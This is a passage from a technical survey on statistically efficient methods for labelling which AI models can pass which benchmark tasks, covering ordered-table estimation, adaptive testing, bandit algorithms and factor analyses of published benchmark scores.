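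The algorithm starts with all models in one group. In each round, it tries to split every group E that is still large enough. The tasks that matter are those on which some model in E succeeds with probability at least p + h and another with probability at most p − h. Suppose the weakest model in E passes the 40 easiest tasks and the strongest passes the 60 easiest. Only the 20 tasks in between matter, and leaving out the other 113 reduces the noise by a factor of about 2.6.

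SoHLoB cannot identify these tasks directly, but it can narrow them down using groups it has already ranked above or below E. If any model in E passes a task, every stronger model also passes it, so a stronger group's average on that task must be at least p + h. If any model in E fails a task, a weaker group's average must be at most p − h. The algorithm drops every task that clearly violates either condition. In the first round there are no other groups, so it keeps every task. In later rounds, each task stays on the lists of only a few groups, and with high probability the combined length of all the lists is at most 3d.

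Next, SoHLoB compares each pair of models in E by their average results on the remaining tasks (partial row sums, in statistics). It repeats the comparison on many smaller sets of tasks, because two models near the middle of the group may differ on only a few of the tasks that separate the group's best model from its worst. To form these sets, the algorithm takes each task in turn and collects others that are slightly easier or harder for the group as a whole, then gradually widens the range. Under double order, the tasks that separate two models lie next to each other in difficulty, so one of these ranges should contain many of them and few others. If the difference on any set is too large for noise to explain, the algorithm records which model is better. Graf and colleagues consider this way of choosing task sets their main innovation.

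The algorithm then divides the group into three sets. The top set contains the models it has found to be better than more than half of the group, the bottom set contains those it has found to be worse than more than half, and the middle set contains the rest. With high probability, every model in the top set really is better than the group's median model, and every model in the bottom set is worse.

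The algorithm never splits a middle set again, because the data do not separate its models from the median. A model in the middle set may be better than some in the top set. Much of the proof shows that such mistakes affect few labels.

The top and bottom sets each contain at most half of the group, so the splitting ends after at most seven rounds for 84 models. It ends earlier for groups with too few models or too few relevant tasks for a reliable comparison. Models still in the same group at the end come out in arbitrary order. To order the tasks, the evaluator swaps the rows and columns of the table and runs the algorithm again.

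Selecting tasks is simpler in a tournament where every better player beats every worse one with probability at least 1/2 + h, because at a threshold of one half, the relevant opponents for comparing a group of players are the players in that group. Earlier algorithms for this case either assumed that h stays well above zero or had running times that grew exponentially with 1/h. SoHLoB avoids both limitations.

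### Averaging over blocks

The evaluator uses half of the attempts to find the two orders and the other half for the block averages described earlier. Each block covers k models by l tasks, where, for σ ≤ 1 and apart from rounding,

k = √(512 × ln(nd) × n / (dλ0h²)) and l = √(512 × ln(nd) × d / (nλ0h²)).

These blocks have the same proportions as the table, and each contains 512 × ln(nd)/(λ0h²) pairs. With that many pairs, the noise in every block average is very likely below h/8.

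If the orders were exact, mistakes would be likely only in blocks that the staircase's boundary crosses. The boundary runs in one direction only, so it crosses at most about n/k + d/l blocks, which contain few enough pairs to keep these mistakes within the rate. Errors in the orders add more mistakes by putting pairs with low success probabilities into blocks that should have a high average, and pairs with high probabilities into blocks that should have a low average. If a single block would be at least as tall or as wide as the table, the method labels every pair 1.

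### Why estimating the whole table is harder

Most earlier work estimated every success probability rather than labelling pairs. Error is usually measured by the sum of squared differences between the estimated and true entries, written ‖M̂ − M‖². For an n × n table with one attempt per pair, the best achievable error is of order n, up to logarithmic factors. Mao and colleagues achieve this with least squares, which finds the doubly ordered matrix closest to the results.

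No one knows how to do this quickly when both orders are unknown. For 84 models and 133 tasks, there are 84! × 133! possible combinations of orders, or about 5 × 10^352. Researchers have therefore looked for faster methods that give up some accuracy. These are their error rates for an n × n table with one attempt per pair, without constants or logarithmic factors:

| Method | Rate | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
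|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (no fast algorithm known) | n | 100 | 10,000 |
| Best known in polynomial time | n^(7/6) | 215 | 46,416 |
| Two-dimensional sorting | n^(5/4) | 316 | 100,000 |
| Sorting by row totals | n^(3/2) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

*Breaking the 1/√n Barrier* uses two-dimensional sorting, which first sorts the tasks roughly by their total number of successes, then groups similar tasks and compares the models on each group. Liu and Moitra improved the rate to nearly n^(7/6) in 2020, and Pilliat and colleagues removed the small remaining excess and extended the result to sparse data. Both used patterns shared by many models, because comparing models only two at a time cannot reach this rate.

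The difference between n and n^(7/6) may be a computational gap, meaning that the data contain enough information but no polynomial-time algorithm can extract it. Several researchers have conjectured that such a gap exists, but nobody had proved it when Carpentier and Verzelen reviewed the field in 2025 and called it an "important open problem".

The conjecture concerns sparse data where both orders are unknown. In their other 2018 paper, on bivariate isotonic matrices, Mao and colleagues show that polynomial-time algorithms reach the optimal rate once the number of attempts is large enough. Pilliat, Carpentier and Verzelen (2022), in *Optimal Permutation Estimation in Crowd-Sourcing problems*, prove that the gap also disappears if the order of the tasks is known. An evaluator might know this order if, for example, human experts had already rated the tasks by difficulty and their ratings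 also held for AI models.

There is no gap under row order alone either, but only because the problem is harder for every method. The best possible rate for estimating a square table becomes n^(4/3), and the algorithm of Pilliat and colleagues reaches it.

### From estimated probabilities to labels

An evaluator who has estimated the whole table can label each pair by checking whether its estimate is at least p. Graf and colleagues state that this gives at most ‖M̂ − M‖²/(4h²) wrong labels, but the factor of 4 is a mistake.

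Suppose that a pair's true success probability is at least p + h but its estimate is below p, so that it gets the wrong label. The estimate is then off by more than h, which adds more than h² to the squared error. If the true probability is at most p − h and the estimate is at least p, the estimate is off by at least h. So every wrong label accounts for at least h² of the squared error, and

L ≤ ‖M̂ − M‖² / h².

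A single pair shows that the printed version fails. If its true value is 0.60 and its estimate is 0.499, with p = 0.5 and h = 0.1, its label is wrong. The squared error is 0.0102, so the printed bound allows at most 0.26 wrong labels, while the corrected bound allows 1.02.

The constant 1/(4h²) is correct for a different loss in the same paper. That loss counts how often a wrong order puts an entry of at least p + h where one of at most p − h belongs, or the reverse. The two entries differ by at least 2h, so their squared difference is at least 4h². The mistake does not affect the rates, but it matters when calculating specific values.

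The corrected bound gives a rate of n/h² for a square table with the least-squares estimate. This rate is optimal for labelling at a fixed noise level with one attempt per pair. The bound gives n^(7/6)/h² with the best polynomial-time estimate. SoHLoB removes the extra factor of n^(1/6), which is about 2 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 1,000,000.

Labels are easier to estimate than probabilities because the algorithm has to locate only one boundary in the table. If the entries take K different values, the algorithm can locate the K − 1 boundaries separately, and Graf and colleagues show that it can estimate the whole table in polynomial time with an error of order K × n. A computational gap can therefore arise only in tables with many different values. Reaching the optimal rate in those tables would require combining information from several boundaries, and Graf and colleagues doubt that any polynomial-time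 algorithm can do this.

### The numbers for 84 models and 133 tasks

In the running example, the formula in the lower bound without its constant is

0.25 × 133 / (1 × 0.1²) = 3,325.

That is 30% of the 11,172 pairs. The constant could change this figure greatly, so it is not a prediction. The constants in the printed proof give a minimum of only about 17 wrong labels, and even that figure is unreliable because one step of the proof leaves out a factor of 4.

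A direct calculation gives a higher minimum. Suppose 36 models are stronger than the other 48, and the evaluator knows which they are. For each task, a coin toss decides whether the 36 strong models all succeed 60% of the time or all 40% of the time. The other 48 succeed 40% of the time on every task. The table is doubly ordered however the coins fall.

The only useful evidence about a task then comes from about 36 attempts by strong models. The best guess from these attempts is wrong about 11.5% of the time, and each wrong guess mislabels 36 pairs. Over 133 tasks, this gives 133 × 36 × 0.115, or about 550 wrong labels. No method can guarantee a lower expected loss at this size and sampling effort.

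An evaluator could also ignore the order, label each pair by the majority of its own results, and toss a coin for ties and untested pairs. In the worst case, this mislabels about 4,800 pairs, or 43%. The best guarantee any method could offer under double order is therefore between about 550 and 4,800 wrong labels, or 5% to 43% of the table.

The upper bound does not narrow this range. If its unknown constant is 1, it allows

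9.32^(7/2) × 133 / 0.01 ≈ 33 million

wrong labels, almost 3,000 times the number of pairs. Even without the logarithmic factor it allows 13,300, which is still more than the whole table. With a constant of 1, one attempt per pair and the same tolerance, the bound says something useful about a square table only when there are more than about 23 million models and as many tasks.

The algorithm would also fail at this size if the evaluator used the printed constants. SoHLoB splits the first group only if the number of models, multiplied by the chance that a given pair appears in one of the 24 samples, is above a limit. Here that product is 3.4 and the limit is more than 600,000, so the algorithm would return an arbitrary order. The formula for the blocks gives a size of about 549 models by 869 tasks, which is larger than the table, so the method would label every pair 1, meaning that every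 model can do every task.

Graf and colleagues needed large constants for their proof to cover every possible table. An evaluator could use smaller ones and check by simulation whether the labels are accurate. Comparing models on the tasks that separate them may well work on 84 models, but the theorem guarantees nothing at this size, so the evidence would have to come from the simulations and from real data. The possible computational gap is unimportant here, because 133^(1/6) is only 2.3, far less than the logarithmic factor of about 2,500.

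### How much the order can save

The rate also indicates how many attempts an assumed order could save compared with testing each pair separately. Suppose that the evaluator will accept wrong labels for a share ε of the pairs. With separate tests, Hoeffding's inequality asks for

k = ln(1/ε) / (2h²)

attempts per pair. If we take the rate literally, without constants or logarithmic factors, and set it equal to ε × n × d, we get

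λ0 = σ² / (εh² × min(n, d)).

Dividing k by λ0 gives the saving:

ε × min(n, d) × ln(1/ε) / (2σ²),

which for pass/fail results is 2ε × min(n, d) × ln(1/ε). The tolerance cancels out. The following table shows by what factor the order would reduce the number of attempts if there are at least as many tasks as models:

| Accepted share of wrong labels | 20 models | 84 models | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
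| 5% | 6.0 | 25 | 300 |
| 1% | 1.8 | 7.7 | 92 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 1.2 | 14 |

A value below 1 means that separate testing needs fewer attempts. These figures are only a guide to the order of magnitude, and the logarithmic factor in the proven upper bound would eliminate every saving in the table. The theorems also don't cover some of the figures. For 84 models, an error rate of 1% and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 30 attempts per pair instead of 230, but the upper bound applies only up to 9.3.

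The saving shrinks as the evaluator demands fewer errors. In separate testing, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while in the ordered formula doubling the attempts only halves the number of errors. Assuming an order is therefore most useful for a rough first labelling of a table with many models. It offers little to an evaluator who has 20 models and can tolerate very few mistakes.

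### What the theorem leaves out

This theory assumes that the evaluator chooses every pair without using earlier results. An evaluator who has just seen a model fail an easy task would probably not try a much harder one next. Saad, Verzelen and Carpentier study ranking when each pair can depend on earlier results in *Active Ranking of Experts Based on their Performances in Many Tasks*, and they assume only that the rows are ordered.

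The theorem also assumes that the untested pairs are random. Published scores are usually missing for other reasons, such as a developer choosing which benchmarks to report. If developers tend to leave out tasks on which their models do badly, block averages will be too high, and collecting more scores selected in the same way will not correct them.

The loss counts a missed capability and a false alarm equally. If an evaluator considers a miss ten times as bad, the weighted loss is at most ten times the number of wrong labels, so the rate still applies with a larger constant. But the method still labels a block 1 only if the average is at least p, while an evaluator worried about misses might use a lower cutoff and retest the borderline pairs.

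The guarantee limits the expected number of wrong labels in the whole table, but not where they occur. In the running example, an error rate of 1% allows 112 wrong labels, which is enough to mislabel all 84 models on the task the evaluator cares about most. A decision about a particular dangerous capability therefore needs direct tests of that capability.

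## What theory gains when each measurement is chosen in turn

Most attempts in random sampling fall far from the boundary between passes and fails. An adaptive evaluator can skip tests whose results the order already implies and work near the boundary. How many tests this saves depends heavily on what the evaluator knows about the orders at the start.

### Known orders and exact results

Suppose the evaluator knows both orders, and one test of a pair reveals its correct label. Each model passes the easiest k of the d tasks and fails the rest, for some k between 0 and d. Binary search finds k by testing the model on the middle task, then repeating on the harder half of the tasks after a pass or the easier half after a fail. Each test halves the number of possible values of k, so log₂(d + 1) tests, rounded up, are enough for each model. For 133 tasks, that is 8 tests.

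Running a binary search for each of 84 models takes 672 tests in total. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) uses a similar series of one-dimensional searches to trace the edge of an area of wildfire smoke.

The evaluator can do better by using one model's results for the next. The method is to walk along the staircase, starting with the strongest model and the hardest task. After a pass, the model also passes all the easier tasks, so the evaluator moves on to the next weaker model. After a fail, all the weaker models fail that task too, so the evaluator moves on to the next easier task. In the earlier example with models A to D, if model A passes task 4 and model B fails it, the walk goes as follows:

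| Test | Result | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| A on task 5 | fail | All models fail task 5 |
| A on task 4 | pass | A passes tasks 1 to 4 |
| B on task 4 | fail | B, C and D fail task 4 |
| B on task 3 | pass | B passes tasks 1 to 3 |
| C on task 3 | fail | C and D fail task 3 |
| C on task 2 | fail | C and D fail task 2 |
| C on task 1 | pass | C passes task 1 |
| D on task 1 | pass | D passes task 1 |

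Every test finishes either a model or a task, so the walk takes at most n + d − 1 tests. That is 8 in this example and 216 for 84 models and 133 tasks, instead of the 11,172 needed to test every model on every task. No method can do much better in the worst case. A table of that size has about 2^204.8 possible staircases, and each test has only two outcomes, so any method may need at least 205 tests.

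The walk is inefficient when one side of the table is much longer than the other. For 20 models and 1,000 tasks, it can take 1,019 tests, while a binary search for each model takes 200.

Adaptive testing also works if the evaluator knows only the order of the models. Under row order, the top k_j models pass task j, and a binary search over the models finds k_j. With 84 models, this takes 7 tests per task, or 931 for the whole table. Random sampling could not use row order as well because its block averages mixed tasks with different patterns of success.

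### Results inside the tolerance band

As the earlier example with model B showed, a result inside the tolerance band does not make the labels inferred from it wrong, and this holds at every step of the walk. If a test gives a pass and the true value is above p − h, double order puts every inferred pass above p − h too. Likewise, if a test gives a fail and the true value is below p + h, every inferred fail is below p + h.

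The walk never tests a pair whose label it has already inferred, so two results inside the band cannot contradict each other either. The whole table has zero loss if the evaluator gets the right result for every tested pair outside the band.

Mistakes outside the band cause many more wrong labels. If the strongest model passes the hardest task by mistake, the walk labels all 133 of that model's tasks as passes. If the model instead fails that task by mistake, the walk labels all 84 models as failing it.

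### Repeating each test

With noisy results, the simplest remedy is to repeat each test until a mistake anywhere in the search is unlikely. If a search uses m tests, Hoeffding's inequality shows that

k ≥ ln(m/ε) / (2h²)

attempts per test keep the chance of any mistake outside the band below ε. For 84 models and 133 tasks, a tolerance of 0.1 and ε = 1%, this gives:

| Orders known in advance | Pairs tested | Attempts per pair tested | Total attempts |
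|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,172 | 697 | 7.8 million |
| Models only | 931 | 573 | 533,000 |
| Models and tasks | 216 | 500 | 108,000 |

The last row comes to 9.7 attempts per pair in the table. The minimax rate suggested that random sampling with unknown orders needs about 30 attempts per pair just to keep wrong labels down to 1%. The savings in the table are guaranteed, with no unknown constants, but only if the orders are exactly right.

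### Thresholding bandits

Statisticians study adaptive choice through bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly decides which of K slot machines, called arms, to play next. In the thresholding bandit problem, the player has T plays to find which arms have an average payoff above a threshold. For a single AI model, each task is an arm and each attempt is a play.

Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *The Influence of Shape Constraints on the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, measure the error by the worst misclassified arm, meaning the one furthest from the threshold. They proved how small a player can keep this distance on average in the worst case, up to constant factors:

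| Assumption about the arms' averages | Distance of the worst misclassified arm |
|---|---|
| None | √(K log K / T) |
| They rise along the list | √(log K / T) |
| They rise to a peak and then fall | √(K / T) |

To keep this distance below the tolerance h, the player needs about K log K / h² plays with no assumption about the averages, and about log K / h² if they rise along the list. Knowing the order therefore reduces the number of plays by a factor of K, which is 133 in the running example.

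Nearly all of that saving disappears if success rises to a single peak and then falls. The highest arm could be the only one above the threshold, and the other arms' results may not show where it is. An evaluator who knows only that there is a peak somewhere along the list of tasks can save little more than one who knows no order at all.

With no assumption, playing every arm equally often is already optimal in this worst case. However the player divides the budget, at least half of the arms get no more than 2T/K plays. If all arms are equally close to the threshold, the player may misclassify any of these, and no other arm's results help. The log K factor arises because the player must classify all of them correctly. Finding only the best arm is easier, with a corresponding error of √(K / T).

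Adaptive choice can still help without an order if some arms are much easier to classify than others. Cheshire, Ménard and Carpentier (2021), in *Problem Dependent View on Structured Thresholding Bandit Problems*, cite a 2016 result by Locatelli and colleagues for this case. The number of plays needed grows with

H = 1/Δ₁² + 1/Δ₂² + … + 1/Δ_K²,

where Δ_k is the distance between arm k's average and the threshold. Suppose that a model's success probability is 0.1 away from the threshold on 10 tasks and 0.4 away on the other 123. H is then about 1,770. Equal numbers of attempts would require about 13,300, because every task would get as many as the hardest ones to classify. An evaluator can therefore save a factor of about 7.5 simply by stopping early on tasks where the result is clear.

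If the averages rise along the list and the budget is large enough, the chance of any mistake falls at about the same rate as if the player had to classify only the arm closest to the threshold.

### Binary search that corrects its mistakes

The algorithm in the first of these two papers can recover from a wrong result, whereas an ordinary binary search never returns to a half it has discarded. At each step, the algorithm plays the arms at the left end, middle and right end of the current interval. If the threshold appears to lie between the two ends, it moves to the half that seems to contain it. Otherwise, either an earlier step went wrong or the new results are misleading, so it returns to the previous, larger interval.

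For 133 arms, the algorithm takes 30 steps, although a search without mistakes would need only about 8. It then lists the visited arms that seem close to the crossing point and returns their median. The acceptable arms are consecutive in the order, so the median is acceptable if more than half of the listed arms are.

With 133 tasks, the proven guarantee shows no advantage over testing each task separately. Using the constants in the second paper, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, one model would need about 76,000 attempts. Testing each task separately takes 475 attempts per task, or about 63,000 in total. An ordinary binary search takes 2,680 attempts, with 335 at each of its 8 steps.

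In *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, Gretta and Price (2023) focused on the constant factors in the number of tests needed. They too accept any answer within a tolerance of the threshold. Their algorithm starts by treating every position of the crossing point as equally likely, then repeatedly tests near the median and updates the probabilities after each result. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.1, it beat ordinary binary search with repeated tests on lists of 1,000 items or more. For a billion items, binary search needed 2.3 times as many tests. Two older algorithms did worse than simple repetition despite their better theoretical rates. Most benchmarks are too short for these refinements to matter, so an evaluator who knows the order can use ordinary binary search.

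### A few exceptions to the order

Real tables may follow an order with a few exceptions, such as the specially trained model D in the earlier example. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (Tao, 2025) studies this case with known orders and exact labels. Let k* be the number of labels that the best staircase gets wrong. The evaluator wants a staircase with few errors but has to run a test to learn each label.

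An evaluator has to test a fixed share of all the pairs to find the best staircase with probability above two thirds. This holds even for a single model with known task difficulties, and even if the evaluator knows k* in advance. The exceptions could be anywhere, and only testing an exceptional pair reveals it.

Accepting up to twice the minimum number of errors on average greatly reduces the number of tests needed, to the order of w × log₂(1 + N/w), where N is the number of pairs and w is the size of the largest set of pairs in which no label implies another. In a doubly ordered table, w is the length of the shorter side, so for 84 models and 133 tasks the expression is about 594. A few exceptions therefore need not make the search much longer, if the evaluator can accept errors on about as many other pairs. But even the best staircase gets the exceptions themselves wrong, so it would miss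 model D's unexpected success even if that were the dangerous capability.

### Comparing two models without knowing the order

An evaluator who doesn't know the order of the models first has to find out which are better. Saad and colleagues, who assume only row order, start with two models.

The simple approach is to give both models randomly chosen tasks and compare their averages. Let x_j be the difference between their success probabilities on task j. Without constants and logarithmic factors, this takes about

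d² / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)²

attempts. The method of Saad and colleagues takes about

d / (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²).

The denominator here is the squared distance ‖M₁ − M₂‖² between the two models' rows. The second expression is never larger than the first and can be up to d times smaller.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and the models differ by 0.4 on 5 of them and not at all on the rest. Averaged over all the tasks, the difference is only 0.02, so random testing takes about 1/0.02², or 2,500 attempts. An adaptive evaluator can look for a task that separates the models. About one task in 20 does, and it takes about 1/0.4² = 6.25 attempts to recognise the difference, so the cost is about 20 × 6.25 = 125. The saving depends on how many tasks separate the two models:

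| Tasks with a difference of 0.4, out of 100 | Random tasks | Adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62,500 | 625 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 25 | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

If the stronger model is better by the same amount on every task, there is nothing to search for and adaptive choice saves nothing.

The algorithm finds the useful tasks by repeated halving. It draws a large random set of tasks, gives them to both models, and keeps the half with the largest observed difference in favour of one model. It then doubles the number of attempts per task and halves the set again. In each round, the share of useful tasks rises by at least a third with high probability, until they make up a large part of the set. The algorithm does the same in parallel for tasks that favour the other model. After each round, it checks whether the average difference on the remaining tasks is too large to be noise,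 and stops if it is.

The evaluator does not know how many tasks separate the models or by how much. The algorithm therefore tries many combinations of these two quantities, starting with those that require few measurements to test.

Saad and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better. Even if a method is given the sizes of all the differences, but not which tasks they belong to, some arrangement of those differences requires about d/‖M₁ − M₂‖² attempts. If the evaluator knew which 5 of the 100 tasks had the differences, about 6 attempts would be enough instead of 125, so most of the attempts go toward finding those tasks.

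As with SoHLoB, the proven version is impractical at this size. In the example with 5 useful tasks, the logarithmic factors in the upper bound multiply the 125 attempts by about 160. With the published constants and a 5% chance of error, a single round with correct guesses would draw 2,048 tasks, with many repeats, and have both models attempt each one 400 times. That is 1.6 million attempts, compared with 80,000 for testing both models 400 times on all 100 tasks.

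In simulations, Saad and colleagues compared their algorithm with one that ranks by averages, designed for tournaments in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016). They simulated two experts on 10 tasks and ran each setting 20 times. Both algorithms always chose the right expert. The new one needed fewer attempts when the experts differed on a small share of the tasks, but the older one did better when they differed on most of them. The data were artificial, so whether adaptive choice helps with AI models depends on how the models' differences are spread across real tasks.

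### Ranking all the models

To rank more than two models, Saad and colleagues add them to the ranking one at a time. They compare each new model with the one in the middle of the current ranking, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. For 84 models, this binary insertion takes at most 461 comparisons, out of 3,486 possible pairs.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of attempts is the sum of d/‖M_i − M_(i+1)‖² over all neighbours in the ranking, and no method can guarantee fewer. The most similar neighbours therefore account for most of the attempts. Telling which of two models is better takes about 100 attempts if they differ by 0.1 on every task, about 10,000 if they differ by 0.01, and about a million if they differ by 0.001. If two models are identical, the algorithm never stops. Developers often release several versions of a model, so very similar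 neighbours are likely in practice.

*Active Seriation* (Cheshire and Issartel, 2026) recovers a hidden order in a related problem, where each test measures how similar two items are. Its algorithm also uses binary insertion, but it allows each comparison to be wrong about a quarter of the time and goes back when later results reveal an inconsistency. This simple method is optimal, whereas passive methods for the same problem have been complicated or suspected of having a computational gap. It also needs a minimum difference between neighbours, and the number of measurements per item grows with the inverse square of that difference.

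An evaluator who only wants to classify the pairs does not need the exact ranking. Swapping two models causes an error only on tasks where one has the correct label 1 and the other 0, and each of these tasks adds at least 4h² to ‖M₁ − M₂‖². If there are m of them, a comparison that finds them costs at most about

d / (4h²m).

The algorithm for two models has a precision setting that lets the evaluator stop testing at that precision and treat the models as equivalent. This limits the number of tests even if the models are identical.

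This limit is still high if the evaluator wants to find every error. With m = 1, d = 133 and h = 0.1, a comparison takes about 3,325 attempts, as many as testing one model 25 times on every task. An evaluator who ignores swaps that affect fewer than 10 tasks needs a tenth as many. This reduction comes from accepting some wrong labels, as it did with random sampling.

Finding only the strongest model can also take fewer tests than ranking all the models. The number needed depends on how much each other model differs from the strongest, so it doesn't matter if two models far down the ranking are similar to each other. Under row order, if the strongest model fails a dangerous task, all the others fail it too, which may be all the evaluator wants to know.

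### When extra structure does not help

A more specific model of the data does not always reduce the number of tests. Heckel and colleagues asked whether adaptive ranking in tournaments needs fewer matches if the win probabilities follow a formula such as Bradley–Terry. Their algorithm assumes no such formula, and no order in the table of win probabilities. It ranks players by their chance of beating a random opponent. In each round, every player not yet placed meets a random opponent, and the algorithm places a player once the results are clear enough.

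They proved that if all win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, knowing the formula can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. Choosing comparisons adaptively can save much more. If n players have evenly spaced average scores, adaptive choice finds the best few in about n² comparisons, while choosing comparisons at random takes about n³.

This is compatible with the result of Saad and colleagues, in which assuming row order saves a factor of up to d. Their method saves attempts when a stronger row's advantage is concentrated on a few tasks. The formulas that Heckel and colleagues consider rule this out because they give a stronger player a similar advantage against every opponent, so averages are already efficient.

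The formulas do help when results are almost certain. If the better player nearly always wins, one comparison settles a pair, and an algorithm can sort n players with about n log n comparisons, while the averaging algorithm would need about n² log n. The τ-bench results suggested that many success rates in AI tests may be close to 0 or 1. If so, an evaluator could gain more from sorting than the theorem implies.

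Relying on a formula also has risks. In a simulation with 10 players, Heckel and colleagues started with a Bradley–Terry table and replaced a growing share of the entries with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for such tables soon needed many more comparisons and often gave wrong answers. The averaging algorithm still found the players with the best averages, but an evaluator cannot use that result to fill in individual entries once the order has broken down.

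Structure can matter more when an approximate answer is enough. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) reviews results on finding the best of n players. With no constraints on the win probabilities, this takes about n² comparisons. Under SST and a limit on how quickly advantages add up along the ranking, an algorithm can find a player within a fixed distance of the best in about n log n comparisons. Classification with a tolerance band is also an approximate problem.

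### Unknown orders, adaptive choice and level sets together

No published theorem appears to give the best achievable error for an evaluator who has a whole table of models and tasks, does not know the orders, chooses tests adaptively and wants only the level set. Graf and colleagues cover unknown orders and level sets but use random tests. Saad and colleagues cover unknown orders and adaptive tests but want an exact ranking. Work on thresholding bandits combines adaptive tests with level sets, but the evaluator knows the order.

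Adaptive choice can be useless if the evaluator doesn't know the orders and accepts no errors. Suppose every model fails every task, except that the strongest model may pass the easiest task. The table is doubly ordered whether or not that model passes. An evaluator who knows the orders can find out which is the case by testing that one pair. Without the orders, the evaluator may have to test all 11,172 pairs, because a fail on one pair gives no clue about which of the remaining pairs might contain the single pass.

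Larger groups of passes are easier to find. If 8 models pass the same 14 tasks, the passes make up 1% of the table, and random testing finds one after about 100 attempts on average, even without noise reduction. Adaptive search is therefore promising for capabilities that several models share across many tasks, but it does not protect against missing a capability that only one model has on one task.

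Two special cases come closer to the full problem. *Clustering Items through Bandit Feedback* (Graf, Thuot and Verzelen, 2025) assumes that there are only two kinds of item. For AI models, this would mean that all models of the same kind have the same success probability on any given task. The method starts with an arbitrary model, searches for one that differs from it, and then searches for a task that clearly separates the two. It then tests every model on that task. If 36 of 84 models are of one kind, and the two kinds' success probabilities differ by 0.4 on 5 of 133 tasks, the search takes about 390 attempts and the final sorting about 525, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The evaluator would still have to label the tasks, but only once for each kind of model. Real models are unlikely to fall into just two kinds, but the approach might work for groups of very similar versions.

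*Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) covers a single list of arms in an unknown order. The player can measure an arm directly or compare two arms in a "duel", which takes less effort. The algorithm uses duels to rank the arms roughly, then direct measurements to find the threshold in that ranking by binary search. It labels the arms that are clearly on one side, then ranks the remaining ones more carefully. It never uses duels to separate two arms that are both far above the threshold. In examples where few of the K arms are near the threshold, it needs about log² K direct measurements, compared with at least a multiple of K for a player without duels. The number of duels can still be as large as the number of direct measurements they replace.

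An evaluator could apply this idea to a single expensive test, such as a long cyberattack exercise. Cheap tasks would replace duels and provide a rough ranking of the models, and the evaluator would run the expensive test only on models near the cutoff. With 84 models and a reliable ranking, an evaluator using binary search would need to run the test on only 7. This works only if the cheap-task ranking places every model that passes the expensive test above every model that fails it.

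## Evidence from published tables of benchmark scores

All of these methods rely on an order among the models, and most also rely on an order among the tasks. Published tables of benchmark scores are the easiest place to look for these orders, because developers and leaderboards have already tested hundreds of models on hundreds of benchmarks. Each column in these tables is a whole benchmark, so each entry is a model's average over many tasks.

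Researchers usually ask how many factors explain the table. A factor gives each model one number and each benchmark one weight, and adds their product to the model's score on that benchmark. The rank of a table is the smallest number of factors that reproduces it exactly, and is unrelated to ranking the models. Most studies use principal component analysis, which subtracts each benchmark's average and then finds the factors, called components, that explain as much of the remaining variance as possible.

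### How many factors explain the scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, up to May 2026. They found 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the table, and concluded that it has about two factors. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, the error was smallest with two factors, with a median miss of 4.6 points for their final method. They also analysed parts of the table that have no gaps:

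| Benchmarks | Models | Variance explained by one component | By two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These parts are small. With four benchmarks there are only four components, so the two largest explain at least half of the variance whatever the data. With six models there are at most five components, so the two largest explain at least 40%. The observed shares are far above these minimums, but no part covers more than 13 of the 133 benchmarks.

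Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, analysed a much larger table with no missing scores, which covers 5,452 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Two components explain 90% of the variance. But all the subjects use the same question format, and many of the models are probably near-copies of each other. In a more varied table, which pools 118 models and 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards, it takes eight components to explain 90% of the variance.

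Earlier studies also found that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-copies and withdrawn models, and found one general factor across 12 tests in the remaining 591. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that this factor explains 65.6% of the variance, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the figure as 85%. Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors, which were reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Models that were good at comprehension also tended to be good at the other two.

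Newer estimates of the size of the general factor differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that it explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% among 19 models on five benchmarks, but also a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that is not among the five.

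The share also depends on which models are in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include both Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and GPT-5.5, and almost any benchmark will rank those two the same way. A wide range of models therefore makes the general factor look large, even if the benchmarks disagree about models of similar strength.

### Why few factors do not mean an order

A table with one factor and no negative numbers is doubly ordered. If M(i, j) = u_i × v_j, a model with a larger u scores at least as high on every task, and a task with a larger v is at least as easy for every model.

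With two factors, this can fail:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model G | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model H | 0.3 | 0.8 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this is a crossing pair. The table has rank 2, but principal component analysis would find only one component. Both tasks average 0.55, and subtracting that leaves +0.25 and −0.25 for model G and the reverse for model H. A single component with opposite weights on the two tasks explains all the variance. The share of variance that one component explains is therefore evidence of an order only if the component's weights all have the same sign.

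If the weights have the same sign, a single component implies row order but not double order. In the earlier two-parameter example, the strong model scores higher on both task X and task Y. With only two models, each task's scores lie equally far above and below that task's average, so one component explains both columns. But the task that is easier for one model is harder for the other.

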